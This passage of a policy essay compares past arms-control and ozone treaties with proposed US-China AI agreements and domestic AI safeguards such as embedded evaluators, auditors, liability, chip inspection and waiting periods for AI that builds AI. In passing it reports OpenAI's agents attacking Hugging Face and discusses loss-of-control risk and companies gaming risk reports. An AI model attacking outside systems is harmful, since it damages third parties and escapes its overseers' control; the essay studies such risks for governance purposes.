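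The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for shipyard inspections, but the parties notified each other of replacement ships, and a battleship took years to build in plain view. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers still exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed by building more of them until a conference in London limited cruiser construction in 1930.

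Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for everyone, from the end of 1936 onward, by giving two years' notice. Japan demanded the same tonnage limit as the two largest navies, failed to get it, and gave notice on 29 December 1934. Three years later it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

Japan had built almost up to its treaty limits, while the United States had stayed well below its own. In March 1934 Congress authorised the ships needed to reach the American limits, so Japan's relative strength was about to fall under the treaty. Powell's condition predicts an early breakdown in this situation. But without a treaty, American industry could outbuild Japan by even more, and later did. Japan's naval officers had also argued over the treaties for years, and those who found a limit of 60% of American tonnage humiliating had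 won. The shift in strength therefore explains the timing of Japan's withdrawal better than the decision to withdraw.

### Missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because if one superpower could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would build more. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. The two countries cut this to one site each in 1974.

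Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with that monitoring. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it. The treaty survived this serious breach, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

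The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not survive the Soviet collapse. The United States came to worry less about an arms race with Moscow and more about missiles from North Korea or Iran. Russia refused the amendments that Washington wanted. On 13 December 2001 President Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing a clause that let a party leave if events jeopardised its "supreme interests". Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect, but the two countries had signed a new limit on deployed warheads in spring 2002.

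The link between the US withdrawal and the shift in power is fairly strong, because a weaker Russia could do less to punish it. But the new missile threats also gave the United States a reason to leave that had little to do with Russia's decline.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop using them entirely. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, supplied by richer countries, to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China and India joined the protocol soon afterward.

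Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose complying costs a country 4 and losing access to the whole world market would cost it 10. The country is better off joining once members make up more than 40% of the market. If its industry later grows and complying costs 6, it still stays, because nearly every country is a member by then and leaving would cost it close to 10.

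Russia missed the 1996 deadline after its economy collapsed. The other members negotiated a new schedule and helped pay to close its factories. Meanwhile, China became the largest producer of these chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and data from air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

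Downs and colleagues pointed out that many polluters were ready to make the early cuts anyway. Companies such as DuPont could sell the replacements. The protocol's good record is therefore partly due to the problem being easy, as well as to good design.

### Why one treaty lasted

| | Washington Naval Treaty | ABM Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others could check | Declarations, ships visible in the yards | Satellites | National reports, measurements of the air |
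| Cost of complying after the shift | High for Japan, which wanted a larger fleet | High for the US, which wanted new defences | Modest, and partly paid by others |
| Leaving | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for all | Six months' notice | One year's notice, then trade restrictions |
| Changing the terms | All had to agree | Both had to agree | A two-thirds vote could speed up existing cuts |

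Good verification was not enough to keep states in an agreement. The ABM Treaty had the best means of detecting cheating of the three agreements, but the United States still withdrew openly. Some members of the Montreal Protocol broke its rules but remained in it. The larger difference is that the protocol's members could revise its schedule without unanimous consent, and a member that left would lose something beyond the agreement itself. Three cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, particularly because giving up CFCs threatened no state's military position.

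Each comparison with AI is imperfect. A battleship's tonnage remained a fair guide to its strength for many years, but developers need less computing power every year to reach the same AI capability. Governments also owned the battleships, whereas the American government would have to control its private AI developers before it could promise China anything about them.

A ban on training certain AI models would be harder to verify by satellite than the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was. Satellites could recognise a missile-defence radar, but when they find a large data centre they cannot show whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The United States and the Soviet Union also expected missile defences to cost a great deal and protect little, while Washington and Beijing now expect AI to make them richer and stronger.

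Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, but nobody has a safe substitute that offers the advantages of frontier AI. CFC emissions can also be measured in the atmosphere, while secretly training a model leaves no such trace. Governments could imitate the Montreal Protocol's trade measures by withholding chips from states that leave an agreement, but this threat would have little effect on China while American export controls already deny it the best chips.

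### What governments have signed on AI

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate on identifying the risks. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which those risks become severe. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

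About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity and didn't say enough about national security. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, which probably explains the American refusal but not the British one. According to Chesterman, many participants found the meeting more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

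The United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because its initiatives were voluntary.

Nobody has needed to withdraw from the Bletchley declaration, and nobody has, because it sets no limit that a state could exceed and no deadline for action. Its text has survived a change of American government and a reversal of American policy, but that is little evidence of how a more demanding agreement would fare.

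### The incident channel and the dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi restarted talks on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again "by November", and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced both as well, calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump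 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but the Chinese text did not use it.

The two countries differed more over the purpose of the dialogue. According to China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). Trump was resisting new curbs the same week (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). When a reporter asked whether talks between two countries were enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

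The AI dialogue between China and the US is part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead those negotiations, chaired the first session. The link to trade gives the dialogue senior officials and regular meetings, but also exposes it to tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

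Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

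Bessent reported the meeting's most specific result, which was that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting contained this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent described it both as a rule that humans should take part in "any" military decision and as a rule that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. An automatic system that shoots down incoming drones would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

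The US and Chinese governments set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. People close to the Chinese negotiators had said there was too little time in September for specific issues, which would have to wait for this round. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November dialogue will discuss), from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists some of the issues to settle: a common definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The same article quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggests that his state could move first and build trust, although California cannot make treaties.

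The channel also depends on governments learning about incidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California's reporting duty did not apply, and no federal law required a report. Under the same rules, the US government might learn of the next incident from the news. A duty to alert China within 24 hours would accomplish little unless American companies first had to report incidents to the US government.

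Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to NDTV. Trump has two years left in office. A written agreement would have a better chance of surviving his departure, although a successor can easily let a dialogue lapse, as happened with the Geneva talks of 2024.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

China's leaders present AI safety and access to AI as parts of the same question. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". China has proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai and promotes open-source models to developing countries. In November it agreed on an AI dialogue with Australia (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*). This policy suits China, which is behind at the frontier and strong in open-weight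 models, but its complaint about exclusion has a basis. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives and a hundred were party to none.

Chinese experts tend to favour safety rules but not a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, they responded to warnings Amodei and Altman had published on 30 November. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most and restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. He thought evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed with Amodei and Altman that AI has already begun to improve itself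 (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*).

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China dialogue on AI should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These requirements overlap with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, so required tests look like a more promising subject than the speed of development.

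Chip controls are the main obstacle in the Chinese accounts. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington had to address the friction its new rules had caused. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's three, but told NDTV that it would not change America's choice to compete.

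### How far ahead the American developers are

Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Stanford HAI's 2026 index describes the gap as effectively closed, because in March the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a ranking based on users' preferences. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, but the lead is about 40 points, which means that users preferred the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons. People comparing everyday answers may also miss differences in hacking or research ability, where a lead would matter most for safety.

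All these figures compare models that outsiders can use or test. If American companies hold back their strongest models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the gap between public models shrinks even though their actual lead does not. China's shortage of chips could widen the gap later. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

Supporters of an American lead argue that it gives developers time to be careful. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its normal pace, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months, and by then the United States has delayed its own progress by

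$$(1-r)\times\frac{L}{1-r} = L$$

months. Spreading the slowdown over a longer time doesn't help. With a lead of nine months, the United States can gain nine months of delay before China draws level, which is less than Amodei wants.

Chinese developers might slow down too, however, if they progress partly by copying published American methods or training on the outputs of American models. Nobody has measured how much of China's pace depends on America's in this way, but if half of it does, the possible delay doubles to 18 months.

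A lead can also make a state less interested in restraint. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", and anyone who believes this has little reason to give up any of a lead for safety. Bessent calls frontier American developers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He blames those models for every AI-based attack, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months before he made that claim.

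The case for parity draws on the ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed when they were roughly equal and which the United States left once it was stronger than Russia. A pause is also fairer between equals, because both give up about the same. If one side is ahead, an equal pause preserves its advantage. Japan rejected terms of that kind in 1934, and Gong Ke's suspicion of powerful people who call for a slowdown suggests that China might reject them now. But parity also makes cheating more tempting, since a few months of secret training could put either side ahead, so an agreement between equals would need better verification.

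Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". If China broke an agreement that nobody could verify, the controls would limit the damage. But China would have to accept both restraint and a continuing shortage of chips, without the kind of compensation that brought poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol.

Bessent avoids the problem by separating the two subjects, telling CNBC that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had nothing to do with the competition over AI. An incident channel also requires little of either country, whichever is ahead. Such agreements could therefore outlast a change in the gap between the two countries, but they would not slow the development of a dangerous model in either one.

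## Designs meant to keep rules in force when power shifts

Most proposals for making AI rules last would have someone other than the developer help enforce them, such as an evaluator, auditor, insurer or trustee. How much these people can do depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and what happens when a company ignores them. The American chemical and nuclear industries each began to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

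### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on areas such as pollution and plant safety, but they judged their own progress. At first the association did not require outside inspections or punish members that did badly.

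King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using data on the toxic releases that plants must report to the US government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

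Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for the possibility that companies that joined might have improved slowly anyway, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep promises to protect their model weights, which are valuable property, longer than promises to prevent harm to outsiders.

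Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives. The operators' shared insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

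INPO needed that backing at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers had failed to act on its criticism for years. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its executives were to blame, and the top two soon left.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became rare. It is hard to measure how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules and there are no non-members for comparison. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid down to a thin liner. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed the damage in time.

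For most of the first two decades of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nuclear plant operators had local monopolies, so careful operators didn't lose customers to less careful ones. When several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, INPO kept all its members, but it was still backed by a regulator and an insurer. AI developers have competed from the start, without a regulator or an insurer in that role.

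### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. Anthropic promised to give this access whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI matched the promise. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which would have been hard to establish from outside.

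METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Criticising a company therefore puts METR's access at risk, though not its fees, because a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also end their access. Mowshowitz noted that trade secrets already limit METR to less access than an employee has.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. If the law required every frontier developer to admit evaluators, no company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

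Amodei's precedent is bank supervision, where government examiners work inside large banks and the banks cannot dismiss them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

Embedded evaluators help most when a company's market position worsens, since they can notice a shortened test that outsiders would miss. In the repeated game between two companies, if a rival's chance of learning about a breach rises from one in ten to one in two, the minimum weight a company must place on the future to keep its promise falls from 0.91 to 0.67. For evaluators to raise that chance, they must be free to publish, which none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied guaranteed.

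As computing power gets cheaper, new developers may reach dangerous capabilities without ever having given an evaluator access. If a government orders a company to remove a safeguard, evaluators have no power to refuse and could at most make the order public, if the law allowed it.

### Licensed auditors

Under Amodei's second principle, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his proposal to let the government block a model's release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would give auditors the kind of backing that INPO has and Responsible Care lacked.

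The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator, which assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could similarly pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign their auditors.

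But the Gujarat auditors were measuring smoke against a fixed limit, and nobody has an equally clear way to measure whether a model might escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with OpenAI's own proposals for regulation. The proposals are written as a list of duties, but they are steps that have to happen in order, and OpenAI has not stated their prerequisites. For instance, an auditor cannot enforce a severe-risk evaluation before someone has decided how to carry it out.

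Companies can also prepare documents specially for the auditor. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each easily game a required risk report if they wanted to.

A company that has lost its lead can't dismiss an auditor it neither hired nor pays, but it can still lobby for a looser standard. A government that wants a particular model quickly can license more lenient auditors. The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence on what happens when the regulator would prefer a favourable result, because Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings.

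### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even if no safety rule covers its model. Liability therefore doesn't weaken as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. Under general negligence law, American courts already hold companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules.

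Liability works less well against very large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth W causes harm H, the share it can pay is at most

$$\frac{\min(W,H)}{H}$$

The threat of damages deters a company least when it is falling behind in the race and most tempted to take risks, because it cannot pay more than it is worth. A company worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value in late November, could pay at most 13% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe. If it fell behind and lost nine tenths of its value, it could pay at most 1.3%. A start-up worth $10 billion could pay at most 0.1%. The victims would also have to prove that the company was at fault.

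Insurers could act before a disaster by charging careless companies more. INPO's inspections help the nuclear industry's insurer do this. But private insurance and contributions from all operators cover only about $16 billion per nuclear accident, and the 1957 Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability to that sum. Lawmakers who require AI developers to buy insurance may face pressure for a similar cap.

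AI insurers also have few past losses to base their prices on. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Compulsory insurance could keep a developer off the market if no insurer would cover it. But a government that depended on the developer might then offer the insurance itself, which would remove the pressure on the developer.

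A new president cannot abolish state negligence law by decree, so liability should withstand most changes of government. Congress could still limit it by statute, and foreign developers with no American assets may ignore a judgment.

### Trusts and foundations

Another approach gives control of a company to people who don't profit from its growth. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and could use their power over its board to resist investors who want a faster release. They might not be able to if the founders and employees united against them.

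OpenAI's non-profit foundation owes some of its power to state governments. In late 2024, OpenAI planned to restructure so that the non-profit would no longer control the business. It dropped this plan in May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. That October, the attorneys general accepted a restructuring under which the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

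These conditions are harder to abandon than a promise in a safety framework because a state official can go to court to enforce them. But officials may be reluctant to do so, since California's economy depends heavily on OpenAI and its competitors.

Formal control has limits, as OpenAI's non-profit board learned when employees forced it to take Altman back in 2023. Neither the Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation has publicly overruled management on the release of a model, so their influence on such decisions is mostly untested. A trust also governs only its own company, so if a competitor gains more computing power, even careful trustees can do nothing about that competitor's model.

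### Verifying large training runs

Governments could check more directly whether developers obey a limit on training by inspecting the chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed that AI chips regularly record a short fingerprint of the model parameters they are working on. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's declared training records. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether it produced the same parameters.

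Sampling works well against large runs. If a secret run uses a fraction *f* of all chips and inspectors check *k* chips at random, the chance that they check at least one from that run is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a run uses 100,000 out of a million chips, inspectors need to check only 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding one that was used in it. For a run on 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000. If developers learn to reach the same capability with a hundredth of the chips, inspectors will have to check about a hundred times as many.

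These calculations assume that inspectors know where all the chips are and that the owners cannot falsify the records. Smuggled chips break the first assumption. Re-running training to check it is also difficult because small rounding differences between chips can add up. Inspectors have to allow for some mismatch without allowing so much that they miss cheating. No government yet uses such a system to enforce a limit on training.

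Inspectors could monitor chips no matter which company led the market, and rivals might trust the results more than a company's own account. The inspectors would still need a government's permission to enter data centres. Governments are more likely to build the simpler parts of a monitoring system first, such as location tracking. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to report their location. Location data would help catch smugglers but would not show whether a chip's owner was training a forbidden model.

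### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei's fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. To prevent a model from building its successor without any human involvement, he proposes a waiting period during which a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models. He suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a competent agency could extend considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor, would give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next.

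The wait limits how long a chain of models, each helping to build the next, can become in a year. It also costs some progress, because researchers must go on using the older model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *W* days costs

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of research at the new speed.

| Waiting period | Most models in the chain per year | Cost if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Cost if it makes research 3 times as fast |
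|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 | 5 days | 9 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 30 days | 60 days |

The numbers of models in the table are calculated as if training took no time, so the real chains would be shorter. The time lost to the wait grows as models become more useful, but it never exceeds the length of the wait. The wait does not limit how much better each model is, so four models that each triple the speed of research would still multiply it by 81 in a year.

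Companies would also dispute which work the rule covers. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under the rule, Anthropic's engineers would have to use an older model for much of this code whenever a new one was waiting. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day rule, but training a model to follow instructions better can make the model both safer and more useful. Evaluators inside the company could check what staff used the new model for.

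As with the White House commitments of 2023, which models the rule covers also depends on whether they are compared with the industry's best model or the company's own. Comparing them with the industry's best would let a company that has fallen behind use each new model immediately and catch up. A company could also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements that each fall below the threshold.

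The fifth principle would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. According to InfoCom, the government could stop training or use of a model that passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Applying this duty to every developer removes much of the competitive disadvantage of caution. If all must wait three months, a company with a three-month lead keeps it. But a company that is running out of money may not survive the delay, and developers beyond the law's reach gain on those that must wait.

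AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. Either way, lawmakers need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

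OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, proposes two principles. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is to require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

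For the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it reads in small pieces called tokens. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave each actual token *xᵢ* a probability *p(xᵢ)* based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i)\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower number means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI methods mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's measurements even though competitors can learn from them how far OpenAI has got.

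Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it measures the result of training. A model that predicts the test text equally well gets the same score even if it was trained with a tenth of the compute. But companies would have to agree on the test text and on the unit of text used to calculate perplexity. Suppose one model divides a text into 250 tokens and another into 200. If their perplexities per token are 8 and 13.5, they predict the whole text about equally well, although the second model's higher score looks worse. A developer could also lower its score by training on the test text.

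Perplexity, like a compute threshold, misses some of what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from more time to work on a problem. The other tests would have to detect those gains, and companies would again have to agree on which tests to use.

OpenAI does not give a number for any limit or name anyone to enforce one, so its proposal requires nothing of OpenAI or anyone else until someone sets the first threshold. It says "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It also complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which gives it a good reason to want shared rules.

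### Objections to the proposals

Supporters of a ban think these measures are too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, Common Dreams reports. The initial waits of 60 to 90 days are too short to prevent that. Preventing it would require longer waits or the fifth principle, and both depend on officials willing to use them.

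Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This problem is especially serious for licensed auditors. A government could block any model that nobody can show is safe, but if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield think, that rule would come close to the ban that Amodei rejects.

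Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an October draft that included none of the sensible proposals in Amodei's essay. According to Common Dreams, the industry wrote that draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says states should mostly be free to go further than federal law and that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

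Others think the regulator would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives this concern a practical basis, since an administration that could block a company's models would have had a stronger means of pressure than a procurement ban. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The government already suspended Fable 5 under export-control law in June, so a clear procedure with a right of appeal might constrain officials more than the current ad hoc approach does.

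Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out, since they can afford many lawyers. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models, but the burden would fall on the few challengers close to the leaders. If a challenger makes a breakthrough, a waiting period stops it from using the new model to pull ahead quickly, so equal waits help preserve the existing ranking. INPO's operators didn't have this problem because they were not trying to overtake one another.

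### Why companies may not simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down instead of relying on legislation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models by three months could look like such a limit, because customers would lose the benefit of companies competing to release better models sooner. Criminal penalties reach $100 million for companies and ten years in prison for individuals, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

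A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous work, but the court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting it. That case helps to explain the law's suspicion of agreements between competitors, since companies can also agree to delay technology that would make their products safer.

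A company may decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, and companies may lobby together for a law. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is less clearly legally safe. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to propose terms to its only rival for ending a price war. A promise to match rivals' safety measures has a very different purpose, but a promise to match their release dates would be closer to the Valassis case.

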